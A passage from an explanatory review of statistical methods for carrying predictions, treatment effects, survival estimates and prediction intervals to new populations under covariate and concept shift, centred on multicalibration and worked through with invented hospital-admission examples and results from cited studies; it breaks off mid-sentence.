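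In the district that is 70 percent urban old, the constant predictor gives 0.40, but the true average is 0.52. The average error among 200 randomly chosen residents would be about 0.12, and adding it to the prediction gives an estimate of about 0.52 with a standard error of 0.035. A predictor that gave the true rates would reduce the standard error only to 0.033, because chance largely decides who goes to hospital. The gain is larger when the outcome is easier to predict. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using predictions along with labels halved the length of the 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.15 to 0.56, in the setting with the fewest labels. Matching that length with labels alone took about four times as many labeled records.

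With enough labels from the target, an analyst can estimate its average more accurately than a source-trained predictor does. If the predictor's average is off by b and the outcome has variance s², it takes roughly s²/b² labels to get a standard error of b. For the constant predictor in the district, that is 17 people. For the corrected forest in the mortality study, it is about 630 people for ages 65 to 69, where the error was 1.99 points, and about 5,400 for the whole population, where the error was 0.52 points. Combining the labels with good predictions reduces the number needed. But the outcome in the mortality study was death within 15 years, so an analyst would have to wait 15 years for labels from the target.

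Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a few targets whose outcomes are quick to collect, especially if the covariate shift assumption is doubtful. It also provides a confidence interval. With many targets it requires many labels, since 400 from each of 50 states makes 20,000. Correcting a district's average may not correct the estimates for its subgroups, because errors in different groups can cancel in the average, and correcting each group separately requires labels from each. Mozer discusses this kind of uneven prediction error as a difference between the method and survey practice.

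An analyst can also combine the two approaches by using a multicalibrated predictor's predictions in the formula. Even a small labelled sample helps test the assumptions. With 400 outcomes from the target, the standard error is at most 2.5 points, so an analyst would have about an even chance of detecting a 5-point bias and would almost certainly detect the planner's 12-point bias.

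## Can treatment effects and survival estimates be carried to a new population?

A randomized trial can measure a drug's effect correctly and still give the wrong figure for the next hospital. Suppose a trial gives a randomly chosen half of its participants a drug meant to prevent hospital admissions. These invented numbers describe the trial and a district that is considering the drug:

| | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Effect | Share of trial | Share of district |
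|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 | 80% | 30% |
| 65 and over | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 20% | 70% |

The average effect in the trial is 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.10 = −0.004, or 4 fewer admissions per 1,000 people treated. In the district it would be 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.064, or 64 fewer. A health authority that relied on the trial's average would probably reject a drug that could help its residents a lot. Trials attract unusual mixes of people. For example, patients with lower incomes may be less likely to take part (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026, *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*).

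### What has to stay the same

Write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Nobody observes both for the same person. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference among people with covariates x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

In the table, τ is the effect for each age group. Averaging τ over the district's residents gives the district's average effect, but only under some assumptions.

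Within the study, there must be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among people with the same covariates, those who got the treatment must not differ systematically from those who didn't in how they would have fared. Randomization ensures this. In an observational study, where doctors and patients choose the treatment, this condition can fail, and the failure cannot be detected from the data. Overlap now requires that every kind of person in the target appears in the study and had some chance there of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. The effect given the covariates must also be the same in both populations.

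This last assumption allows the risks to differ. If older people in the district had a risk of 0.50 without the drug and 0.40 with it, the effect would still be −0.10. But whether the effect carries over depends on how one measures it. In the trial, the drug removes a quarter of older people's risk. If it did the same in a district where their risk without it was 0.60, the effect would be −0.15. When the untreated risks differ, the risk difference and the risk ratio can't both carry over. A treatment effect is also harder to check than an ordinary prediction, because if nobody in the district takes the drug yet, following its residents reveals only their risk without it.

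### Correcting a model of effects

Kern and colleagues developed Multi-CATE, a method for estimating treatment effects in target populations that the analyst doesn't know in advance. Its simplest version starts from a T-learner, which fits one model, μ₁, to the treated people and another, μ₀, to the untreated, then subtracts μ₀'s prediction from μ₁'s. In the extreme case where both models are constant, they predict 0.156 with the drug and 0.160 without it, so the estimated effect is −0.004 for everyone. This estimate is right on average in the trial but useless for the district.

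Multi-CATE fits the two models on part of the data. It then runs MCBoost on the rest, separately for treated and untreated people, until each model is multiaccurate. In the example, an auditor that checks people aged 65 and over detects predictions that are 0.144 too low with the drug and 0.24 too low without it. Correcting both gives the right effect of −0.10.

If both corrected models reach the tolerance α, the estimated effect τ̃ satisfies

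|E\_t[τ̃(X) − τ(X)]| ≤ 2α

for every target whose odds belong to the auditor's family. The proof applies the argument for averages to each model in turn. The factor 2 is there because one model may be too high and the other too low. The same limit applies to the effect within a group if the family contains the product of the group function and the odds.

The odds here compare the target with the treated people, and separately with the untreated people, instead of with the whole study. For treatment t they are

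w\_t(x) = w(x) × P(T = t) / e\_t(x),

where w(x) is the usual density ratio and e\_t(x) is the chance that someone with covariates x gets treatment t. In a trial that assigns everyone with the same probability, the second factor is 1. In observational data it can be large. If half of all patients got the drug but only 10 percent of those aged 65 and over did, each treated older patient would need a weight of 3.5 × 0.5/0.1 = 17.5 to represent the district. The auditor's family would have to include weights of this size.

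Multi-CATE can also correct a DR-learner, where DR stands for doubly robust. This method gives each person a pseudo-outcome,

φ = (T − e₁(X)) / (e₁(X)(1 − e₁(X))) × (Y − μ\_T(X)) + μ₁(X) − μ₀(X),

and regresses it on the covariates. With equal randomization, the fraction is 2 for treated people and −2 for untreated people. Suppose the models predict the true risks. A treated older patient who goes to hospital then gets 2 × (1 − 0.30) − 0.10 = 1.3, and one who doesn't gets 2 × (0 − 0.30) − 0.10 = −0.7. Neither value looks like an effect, but since 30 percent go to hospital, the average is −0.10. MCBoost can therefore treat φ as the outcome and correct the effect model directly. Kern and colleagues prove that correcting a T-learner over a rich enough family achieves nearly the same.

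### What the simulations found

In the simulations without hidden confounding, each person had ten covariates. The treatment effect depended on two of them in one simulation, where individual effects had a standard deviation of roughly 6, and on all ten in the other, where the standard deviation was typically about 9. Kern and colleagues trained the models on between 500 and 5,000 records and corrected them with another 500 from the same source, using a ridge or tree auditor. They then estimated effects in target populations whose covariates differed increasingly from the source's, and repeated each setting 25 times.

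The table gives the average error in the estimated average effect under a medium shift, with the ridge auditor. A positive number means the estimate was too low. A causal forest is a random forest adapted to estimate effects, and the weighted version used the target's covariates.

| Method | Two covariates, 500 records | Two covariates, 5,000 records | Ten covariates, 500 records | Ten covariates, 5,000 records |
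|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 4.24 | 2.47 | −11.09 | −8.02 |
| T-learner, corrected | 3.01 | 1.83 | −9.26 | −7.51 |
| DR-learner | 3.69 | 1.27 | −8.58 | −4.79 |
| DR-learner, corrected | 3.28 | 1.40 | −6.96 | −4.55 |
| Causal forest | 5.26 | 2.02 | −8.57 | −5.38 |
| Causal forest, weighted | 1.52 | −1.86 | −4.95 | 0.18 |

The correction usually helped, but large errors remained. Part of the gain with 500 training records may come from the extra 500 records that only the corrected models received. With 5,000 training records, the extra data matter much less, and the correction still reduced the T-learner's bias from 2.47 to 1.83 in the first simulation.

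The remaining errors don't contradict the guarantee. Kern and colleagues set the tolerance to one millionth but stopped after at most five rounds to avoid overfitting, so the corrected models were probably far from multiaccurate at that tolerance. The results show how well such a short correction works with 500 records.

The correction can also go wrong. With 2,000 training records and a medium shift in the first simulation, the corrected T-learner's mean squared error for individual effects was 541, compared with about 14 at slightly weaker and slightly stronger shifts. One failed run out of 25 would explain this. Analysts should test a corrected model on separate data before publishing it.

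### Combining a small trial with a large observational study

The Women's Health Initiative studied hormone replacement therapy in both a trial and an observational study. In the observational study, women who took hormones had an average systolic blood pressure 3.2 mmHg lower than women who didn't. In the trial, the hormone group's average was 0.5 mmHg higher. The observational comparison was misleading because the treated women's pressure was already 3.5 mmHg lower at baseline.

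Multi-CATE can fit its outcome models on the observational study and then use the trial data to correct them. The trial data are then needed only to find the existing models' errors, which may take fewer people than building new models. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory doesn't prove this.

They trained the models on half of the 52,335 women in the observational study and corrected them with samples of 250 to 1,500 of the trial's 14,531 women. When the only covariates were age and ethnicity, the correction reduced the T-learner's bias even with small trial samples, and the corrected T-learner had the lowest squared error for most sample sizes. Models trained on the trial samples alone had little bias, but their estimates varied a lot when the sample was small.

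The correction did not help when baseline blood pressure, smoking and body mass index were added as covariates, probably because subtracting baseline pressure already removes most of the confounding. After that subtraction, the average difference between treated and untreated women is about +0.3 mmHg in the observational study and +0.6 mmHg in the trial.

The women in the test set came from the same trial as those in the correction data. The case study is therefore evidence that a small trial can correct confounding, but it doesn't test transfer to a different population. Kern and colleagues simulated such a transfer with a trial of 500 people. Models trained on the trial alone did best when its participants resembled the target population. When the covariates differed strongly between the two groups, a T-learner corrected with a tree auditor had the lowest squared error.

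The trial is essential here. Kern and colleagues also state that, for confounded data without a trial, the bias is at most 2α if the family contains a particular weight function, but this cannot hold in general. The group functions depend only on covariates, so the observed outcome rate among treated people with covariates x passes every audit on such data. Under confounding, that rate still differs from the rate that would result if everyone with those covariates got the treatment.

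### Patients who leave before the outcome

Medical studies often record the time until an event such as death or a heart attack. Statisticians call patients censored if they move away or the study ends before the event happens. Researchers know only that these patients had not had the event when they were last seen. Leaving them out, or counting them as survivors, would bias the estimates.

Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, replace each patient's outcome with a pseudo-observation (a different construction from the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome). It is

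θᵢ = N·θ̂ − (N − 1)·θ̂₋ᵢ,

where θ̂ is an estimate from all N patients, such as the share who survive four years, and θ̂₋ᵢ is the same estimate without patient i. For θ̂ they use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the shares of patients who survive each time somebody dies, counting only those still under observation. Here is an example with five patients:

| Patient | What the study recorded | Pseudo-observation |
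|---|---|---|
| A | Died after 1 year | 0 |
| B | Left after 2 years | 0.67 |
| C | Died after 3 years | −0.33 |
| D and E | Alive after 4 years | 1.17 each |

Four of the five patients outlived A, and two of the three still under observation when C died outlived C, so the survival estimate is 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53. Without B it would be 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.50, so B's pseudo-observation is 5 × 0.533 − 4 × 0.50 = 0.67, which is the share of patients observed beyond two years who were still alive after four. Pseudo-observations can lie below 0 or above 1, but the average over all five patients equals the estimate of 0.53. Without censoring, they would be 0 for patients who died and 1 for those who survived.

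The same formula works for restricted mean survival time, the average number of years lived within a fixed period. For B, it gives 3.67 of the four years. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) proves that a censored patient's value for survival time is never shorter than the time the study followed them.

Ye and Li's version of MCBoost treats the pseudo-observations as outcomes. These are noisy for individuals but approximately right on average for people with the same covariates, as long as censoring is unrelated to covariates or survival. That assumption fails if frail patients tend to drop out early. Ye and Li also offer a weighted version in which censoring may depend on a few broad categories of covariates, but this version requires a model of who drops out. They also assume that people with the same covariates have the same distribution of event and censoring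 times in the source and the target.

Under these assumptions and with enough data, the error in the target's survival probability has roughly the same limit as the error in other averages. For restricted mean survival time, the error for one person can be as large as the whole period, so the misspecification error is multiplied by the length of that period. Over ten years, a misspecification error of 0.05 could add half a year to the limit. Ye and Li tested the method in simulations and on cardiovascular risk in two large cohort studies, and concluded that it is comparable to or better than propensity weighting.

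Another approach enforces multicalibration during training. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) presents GRADUATE, a model whose average predicted survival must stay close to the Kaplan–Meier curve at every time step. The paper criticizes a common training loss that treats patients as certain to survive after they are censored, and finds a similar problem in a survival version of MCBoost. An analyst who only has access to a finished model would still need to correct it.

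### When the target publishes only a summary

A hospital may be unable to share patient records but willing to publish a table of averages. Entropy balancing weights the source records so that their weighted averages match the published ones, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. Sheng and colleagues explain that the resulting estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome or the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the published covariates.

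Neither is true of the district in the four-cell example, where 70 percent of residents are both urban and old. The district would report that 80 percent of its residents are urban and 80 percent are old. Entropy balancing assumes that the two traits are independent, so it estimates that 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of residents have both. The estimated admission rate is then 0.472, while the true rate is 0.52.

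Sheng and colleagues developed a method that lets the analyst choose another form for the odds. An analyst who suspected that the district differed from the source only in its share of urban old people would recover the 70 percent, and hence the 0.52, from the same table. But both models fit the table perfectly, so the analyst cannot tell from the published figures which is right. Sheng and colleagues also provide a test that can reject some models, but not in a case like this.

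In their simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, 1,000 people in each population and a strong interaction in the shift, the unadjusted source average was 5.2 percentage points too low. The entropy balancing estimate was 1.9 points too low, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the truth only 76 percent of the time. When given the correct form of the odds, the new method had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the truth 95 percent of the time. With a wrong form, its bias was similar to that of entropy balancing.

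They also estimated two-year mortality among 1,395 breast cancer patients with low household incomes, using the records of 3,140 patients with high incomes. Entropy balancing removed only part of the difference. Adding an interaction between tumour size and age brought the estimates close to the observed mortality, which lay within the confidence intervals. The test was demanding because the two groups were also diagnosed five years apart. It concerned average outcomes, but an analyst with trial data could weight the treated and untreated participants the same way and compare their outcomes.

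### The price of not knowing the target

If the target's individual covariates are available, an analyst can estimate the odds and use a doubly robust estimator. For a trial, the estimator averages the predicted effects over the target and adds the weighted average of φ − τ̂(X) in the trial. In the two-group example, adding the correction of −0.060 to the constant prediction of −0.004 gives the district's true effect of −0.064.

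In simulations by Kern and colleagues, using this information to weight a causal forest towards the target removed nearly all of the forest's bias when there were 5,000 records and the effect depended on ten covariates. The corrected DR-learner kept most of its bias in the same setting. But with 500 records, two relevant covariates and the strongest shift, weighting raised the forest's mean squared error for individual effects from 54 to 100, compared with 23 for the corrected T-learner.

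An analyst who doesn't know the target also can't check for overlap. The advantage is that many hospitals can use the same model without sharing their records, although applying a flexible model such as a forest generally takes more than a table of averages. As when estimating averages, an analyst with a few thousand trial records and only one target does better to collect and use that target's covariates.

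## Do individual predictions also stay accurate in the new population?

A planner needs the average risk across a district, but a doctor there needs the risk of a particular patient. Errors in individual predictions can cancel out in the average, so a guarantee that the average is accurate does not help the doctor.

### Average, calibration and individual error

Assume covariate shift, so that the true rates p\* are the same in the source and the target. An analyst might want the average prediction in the target to be right. A stronger aim is calibration there. The doctor needs a small individual error,

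D\_t(p) = E\_t[(p(X) − p\*(X))²].

The district with 70 percent urban residents and balanced ages shows how far apart these aims are. Its true average is 0.40.

| Predictor | Average prediction | Calibrated in the district? | D\_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.40 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.40 | Yes | 0.04 |
| True rates the wrong way round | 0.40 | No | 0.16 |

The planner could use any of the three. A small D\_t, however, guarantees that the error in the average and the average calibration error are also small, because neither can exceed the square root of D\_t. If D\_t is 0.0025, both are at most 0.05.

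A low individual error in the source also limits the error in the target, but the limit is weaker when the target has many people who are rare in the source. Since D\_t(p) = E\_s[w(X)(p(X) − p\*(X))²], the target error is at most the source error multiplied by the largest density ratio. With a source error of 0.001, the limit is 0.0028 for the district where 70 percent are urban old, but 0.05 for a target drawn entirely from a group that makes up 2 percent of the source. Nobody observes p\*, so the analyst cannot check the source error directly and needs a condition that can be tested with data.

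### When multicalibration forces accuracy

Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration can be such a condition. Their theorem concerns a predictor that takes m different values and a family of functions that meets two requirements, explained below. If the predictor is multicalibrated on the source with tolerance γ⁶/(256m²), its squared error in every covered target is at most 3γ above the lowest possible (D\_t(p) ≤ 3γ).

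One requirement is closure under density ratios, meaning that if the family contains a function h, it must also contain w·h for the density ratio w of every covered target. Checking w·h on the source amounts to checking h on the target, so the predictor stays multicalibrated on the target. This requirement is strong because it applies repeatedly, so once w·h is in the family, w·w·h must be too. Trees of limited depth don't meet it, because multiplying a tree by odds that are also represented by a tree can give a deeper tree.

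The other requirement is a version of the weak learning assumption that Globus-Harris and colleagues used. It applies to every part of a covered target that contains more than a share γ/m of the people. If the true rates predict the outcome in that part better than the best constant by a margin of γ, some function in the family must also beat the best constant by γ.

Together, the two requirements prevent many people in the target from having the prediction v but very different true rates. If many did, weak learning would guarantee a function in the family that predicts their outcomes better than v does. Such a function would reveal a violation of multicalibration, but closure rules out a large violation in the target.

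In the four-cell example, linear functions of location and age fail the weak learning requirement, but they meet it after closure. In the district with 70 percent urban residents and balanced ages, the density ratio is 0.6 for rural people and 0.8 higher, or 1.4, for urban people. Multiplying this ratio by the group function for old people produces a term for people who are both urban and old. With that term, the family contains every function of the four cells, and the constant predictor no longer passes. With 50 covariates instead of two, closure can add an enormous number of products, and the auditor has to search all of them.

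The tolerance is far more demanding still. A value of γ = 0.1 would be useless, because 3γ is then 0.3, while a predictor that always gives 0.5 has an individual error of at most 0.25. To guarantee something slightly better than the constant predictor's 0.04, take γ = 0.01, which limits D\_t to 0.03 and the typical error for one person to about 0.17. With m = 10, the tolerance is

0.01⁶ / (256 × 10²) = 10⁻¹² / 25,600 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

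This limits the square of the violation, averaged over the predicted values, so the violation itself may be about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Estimating a single average that precisely would take several quadrillion records. The theorem explains why sufficiently rich multicalibration leads to accurate individual predictions, but no analyst could use it to certify a real predictor.

### Auditing against rival predictors

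Deng and colleagues reach individual accuracy by a more direct route. Because the average of Y among people with covariates X is p\*(X), the individual error in the target can be written as

D\_t(p) = E\_s[w(X) · (p(X) − p\*(X)) · (p(X) − Y)].

The right-hand side has the form of a multiaccuracy violation, with w·(p − p\*) as the group function. The analyst knows neither w nor p\*, but can choose classes of propensity models σ and alternative predictors q, and audit every product w\_σ·(p − q). If no violation exceeds α, then D\_t is at most α plus a term for the error when the best σ and q approximate the true odds and p\*.

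It may seem circular to require a rival close to p\*, since that is what the analyst is looking for. But the same audit also gives a guarantee without one. The identity

2(p − q)(p − p\*) = (p − q)² + (p − p\*)² − (q − p\*)²

implies that, if the target's odds are in the class, D\_t(p) ≤ D\_t(q) + 2α for every rival q. In each covered district, the predictor is therefore nearly as accurate as whichever rival happens to be best there. To keep the excess below 0.03, a tolerance of 0.015 is enough.

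This is a much more realistic tolerance than 10⁻¹⁷, but the guarantee is only relative to the rivals. If none of them can represent the pattern in the four cells, a poor predictor may still pass the audit. The auditor also has to search over all pairs of σ and q, and the functions it searches change whenever p changes.

### One predictor for many decisions

Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but people who act on predictions often care more about one than the other. A loss function describes their priorities by assigning a penalty to each combination of action and outcome. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced predictors that serve many loss functions at once. Given a family of losses and a class C of decision rules, a predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, acting on its predictions gives an average loss at most ε higher than that of the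 best rule in C for that loss.

Acting on a prediction v means choosing the action with the lowest expected loss if the outcome had probability v, as in the rule about taking an umbrella. This choice depends on the loss but not on the population, so a hospital with its own priorities needs no new training data. Multicalibration is enough to produce omnipredictors, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) restates the original result that efficient omnipredictors exist for all convex losses, whatever the distribution of the data.

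Later work found less demanding ways to achieve omniprediction. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that multiaccuracy together with ordinary calibration is enough, and *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) obtains a smoothed form of omniprediction from a routine that achieves only multiaccuracy.

The converse fails. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor need not even have the right average. The proof moves an omnipredictor's predictions towards the true probabilities, which can only reduce the loss. For example, predicting 0.4 in all four cells gives an omnipredictor for rules that use only location or only age, because each of those groups has a rate of 0.4. Raising the prediction for the urban old to their true rate of 0.6 keeps this property but moves the average prediction to 0.45, when the true average is 0.40. A planner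 who needs accurate averages therefore cannot rely on omniprediction alone, even in the source population.

The standard theory also concerns a single population. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes the underlying distribution as fixed, and the tests in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* all use one joint distribution. Suppose that a home visit costs 0.5 and prevents an admission that would cost 1. With a prediction of 0.4 for everyone, the clinic visits nobody. These are the average costs per person:

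| Rule | Source | District with 70% urban old |
|---|---|---|
| Visit nobody (constant predictor) | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Visit everyone who is old | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Visit those with a true rate of at least 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

No rule based on age alone beats the constant predictor in the source population, but visiting all old people beats it in the district, so the omniprediction guarantee no longer holds after the shift.

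The omniprediction guarantee survives if the analyst prepares for the shift. Ye and Li proved that auditing the products of the odds and the group functions makes a predictor multicalibrated in the target. If the group functions are those that omniprediction requires, the usual theorem applies in the target, with an error that grows as the family fits the odds less well. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) takes a similar approach to a harder problem, in which decisions influence the outcomes. The designer has to allow for the possible shifts during training, but the user can then apply a fixed decision rule without identifying the population.

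### A benchmark that needs no target outcomes

These guarantees all assume covariate shift. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) drops that assumption for classifiers, which answer yes or no instead of giving a probability. The learner has labelled source records and the covariates of the target, and is compared with a class F of classifiers.

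An older bound limits the target error rate of a classifier h to the sum of three terms:

- the error rate of h in the source,
- λ, the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in F achieves,
- the discrepancy, which is the largest increase, from source to target, in how often h disagrees with a classifier in F.

Stavropoulos replaces the source error with something that training can bring close to zero. The new benchmark, the shift multiaccuracy error, is

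SMAE(h) = the largest value, over f in F, of P\_t(h(X) ≠ f(X)) − P\_s(Y ≠ f(X)).

This quantity is small if, for every candidate f, h disagrees with f on the target at most slightly more often than the labels disagree with f on the source. Computing it requires no outcomes from the target. If there is no shift, the labels are +1 and −1, and F contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, it equals half the usual multiaccuracy violation.

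The main bound follows in two steps. Let f\* be the classifier that achieves λ. Where h is wrong in the target, either h disagrees with f\* or f\* is wrong too. The disagreement is at most SMAE(h) plus the source error of f\*, and the source and target errors of f\* add up to λ. The target error is therefore at most SMAE(h) + λ. In addition, SMAE(h) is at most the multiaccuracy error on the source plus the discrepancy. Together,

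target error ≤ multiaccuracy error + λ + discrepancy.

If the same classifier is best in both populations and is wrong 10 percent of the time in each, λ is 0.2. The older bound is then 0.3 plus the discrepancy, and the new one is 0.2 plus the discrepancy.

A classifier with a better bound can still make more errors. In the four-cell example, a classifier that answers yes exactly where the true rate is above 0.5 is wrong 30 percent of the time. A randomized classifier that answers yes with the true probability p\*(x) has no multiaccuracy error, but is wrong 40 percent of the time. The randomized classifier does better only if the labels change. If every outcome in the target were the opposite of the first classifier's answer, that classifier would always be wrong, and the randomized one would be wrong 70 percent of the time. Stavropoulos proves that SMAE(h) is the most by which the target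 error can exceed λ, across all ways of labelling the target. This makes it a good benchmark for someone who knows nothing about the target's outcomes, but too cautious for someone with reason to believe in covariate shift.

An analyst cannot calculate the bound, because estimating λ requires outcomes from the target. Finding a suitable classifier can also be slow. For classifiers that apply a threshold to a weighted sum of d normally distributed covariates, Stavropoulos shows that a large class of algorithms takes time on the order of d raised to a multiple of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed shift multiaccuracy error. This holds even though the algorithm may return no answer when it detects a shift. The proof uses a result from *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* that multiaccuracy is about as hard to achieve as ordinary learning. The work is purely theoretical, and its guarantees may require a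 randomized classifier.

### Prediction intervals for unseen populations

When outcomes are hard to predict, a doctor may prefer a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability. Conformal prediction, a common way to construct such ranges, uses labelled records to choose a threshold that gives, for example, 90 percent coverage. It assumes that new cases come from the same population as the records.

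Suppose a hospital tells every patient that they will probably stay no more than ten days. In the source population, half the patients are under 65. The prediction is true for 98 percent of them and 82 percent of older patients, so its coverage is 90 percent. In a hospital where 80 percent of patients are 65 or older, coverage falls to 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.82 ≈ 85 percent.

Deng and colleagues correct such limits with HappyMap. Its audit compares actual with desired coverage, weighting patients by the odds w\_σ from each propensity model in a chosen class. Coverage in any target under covariate shift is then within α + β of the desired level, where β is the root-mean-square distance, over the source, between the target's true odds and the closest odds in the class. An earlier method for conformal prediction under covariate shift required the exact odds.

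The value of β can be large. For the district where 70 percent of residents are urban and old, even the closest odds from a logistic regression with one term for location and one for age are off by about 0.17. A limit designed for 90 percent coverage is then guaranteed only 73 percent coverage, minus α. The theorem also assumes a continuous outcome whose distribution, given the covariates, has no sharp peaks.

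Predictions can also have correct coverage and still be useless to the individual. Deng and colleagues point out that a random rule can achieve correct coverage. For lengths of stay, giving a random 90 percent of patients an unlimited range and the rest a range that no stay can fall in yields 90 percent coverage in every population. One remedy is to require correct coverage among the people who receive each limit, which is the analogue of full multicalibration. Another is to start from good limits, because Deng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the correction increases the limits' squared distance from the ideal limits by at most a constant factor.

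**Unknown mixtures of known groups.** *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses multicalibration for a different part of the problem. The method assumes that source and target are mixtures of the same domains, such as types of image, in different and unknown proportions. It trains a second model, a domain classifier, to predict the probability that a case comes from each domain. It then weights the calibration records from each domain by these probabilities and picks the lowest threshold at which the weighted coverage reaches the desired level.

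Wang and colleagues prove that this works if the domain classifier, rather than the outcome predictor, is multicalibrated over all possible targets. Multiaccuracy is enough if the method first averages the domain probabilities over a sample of the target. Even multiaccuracy is a demanding condition, because for a target drawn from a single domain, the average predicted probability of that domain has to be 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, the classifier must be certain about every case, so the condition holds for such targets only if the covariates reveal the domain.

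Images usually do reveal it. The researchers divided the ImageNet validation images into 26 domains of three classes each, or 15 domains of 17 classes each, and simulated 100 targets with random proportions. The table gives the mean coverage and its standard deviation across targets, in percent, for a vision transformer with a desired coverage of 90 percent:

| Domains and shift | Standard method | True proportions known | Weights for each image | Weights averaged over target |
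|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26, strong | 90.5 ± 2.6 | 91.2 ± 0.6 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 91.2 ± 0.6 |
| 26, mild | 89.9 ± 1.1 | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 91.2 ± 0.3 |
| 15, strong | 90.2 ± 2.4 | 90.1 ± 0.3 | 90.0 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 0.3 |
| 15, mild | 90.0 ± 0.9 | 90.1 ± 0.2 | 89.9 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.2 |

The standard method's coverage is right on average but varies from target to target. Both versions of the new method remove most of this variation and come close to what is possible when the proportions are known. With 26 domains, their coverage is about one percentage point too high, partly because the method is conservative when each domain has few calibration images.

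These results support the weighting more than they support multicalibration, because the researchers adjusted the domain classifiers with a simpler technique, temperature scaling for several domains. They cited Hansen and colleagues' finding that well-trained models are often nearly multicalibrated already.

Another version needs no domain labels and instead gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Wang and colleagues also used it to detect false answers that the language model LLaMA-3-8B gave to varying mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions. The share of false answers it caught varied less between mixtures than with the standard method. This version has no proof, and its results depend on a setting that balances correct average coverage against low variation between targets.

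### Shifts that nobody specified in advance

An analyst may not know the domains or the form of the shift when training the predictor. Ye and Li simulated this situation with an outcome that depended on its covariates partly through a sine curve, a square and a product. They corrected a linear model and a random forest, then tested them on subgroups and reweighted populations defined by nonlinear functions of two covariates. The auditors had no information about these targets.

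Corrections with a constant or linear auditor reduced the bias and squared error only a little, while a tree auditor reduced both much more. The theory predicts this, because a linear function cannot follow weights that are high at both ends of a covariate and low in the middle, while a tree can do so with two splits. Ye and Li recommend matching the auditor to the expected shift if the analyst has some idea of it, and otherwise using a flexible auditor such as a tree. But a tree is not always the safer choice. The ridge auditor did better than the tree auditor in the voting experiment by Kim and colleagues, where most of the shifts were logistic.

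An auditor cannot make up for a missing covariate if the other covariates carry no information about it. In a related experiment, Ye and Li hid the two demographic variables, gender and ethnicity, from the auditor and did not divide the data by group. The bias within demographic groups then hardly fell, even when the auditor used trees. In the face experiment, other features had carried information about skin colour, but here the remaining covariates were unrelated to the hidden ones.

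The simulated outcome shows how large the remaining errors can be. Compared with white women, the demographic variables lower the outcome by 0.7 for white men, and raise it by 0.8 for black women and 0.5 for black men. If the four groups are equally common, the best predictor without these variables adds the average effect, 0.15, to everyone's prediction. Its predictions are therefore 0.85 too high for white men and 0.65 too low for black women. In a target population of only white men, predictions would be 0.85 too high on average, even if the recorded covariates had the same distribution as in the source.

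## What if the link between covariates and outcome changes too?

In Ye and Li's simulation, a target population of only white men would be a case of concept shift, because people with the same recorded covariates would have lower outcomes there than in the source population. The 2022 theorem about averages and Ye and Li's extensions of it assume that there is no concept shift.

Missing variables are a common cause of such changes. Suppose that half of the urban old in the four-cell example live alone and have a 0.9 risk of admission, and half live with relatives and have a risk of 0.3. The average risk for the urban old is then 0.6, but it is 0.3 in a district where all of them live with relatives. This would be ordinary covariate shift if the data recorded who lives alone. Because the data don't, people with the same recorded covariates have different admission rates in the two places.

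A missing variable that affects both the covariates and the outcome is called a hidden confounder. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) points out that a change in such a variable can alter the mix of covariates, the overall outcome rate and the relation between covariates and outcome all at once. Changes in rules or measurements can also alter that relation. In one of the paper's examples, whether a household receives food stamps depends on its state's eligibility rules. A hospital that starts counting overnight observation as an admission would raise its recorded admission rate even if its patients' health stayed the same.

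Concept shift is especially common in tables of data about people. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts such tables with image data, where mainly the mix of images changes because people label images much the same way everywhere.

### A change that source data cannot reveal

Take the district where 70 percent of residents are urban old and each other cell has 10 percent, and let the rate for the urban old fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The true average is now

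0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.31.

A predictor that gives the true source rates still estimates 0.52, so in a district of 10,000 people the planner would prepare 2,100 too many beds. No correction based on source data and covariate groups can fix this, because the predictor already has zero error in every such group. The source records and the list of residents are the same whether the district's rate is 0.6 or 0.3. Any method that uses only these data gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be off by at least 0.105 in one of them.

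The constant predictor's estimate of 0.40 is closer to the truth here, although it is wrong in every cell of the source. Learning the source better can therefore make the estimate for the target worse. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) derives a similar effect for linear regression with many covariates, where more training data can increase the error in the target if the shift is strong enough.

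### Groups that depend on the outcome

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration by letting a group function depend on the outcome as well as the covariates. The condition becomes

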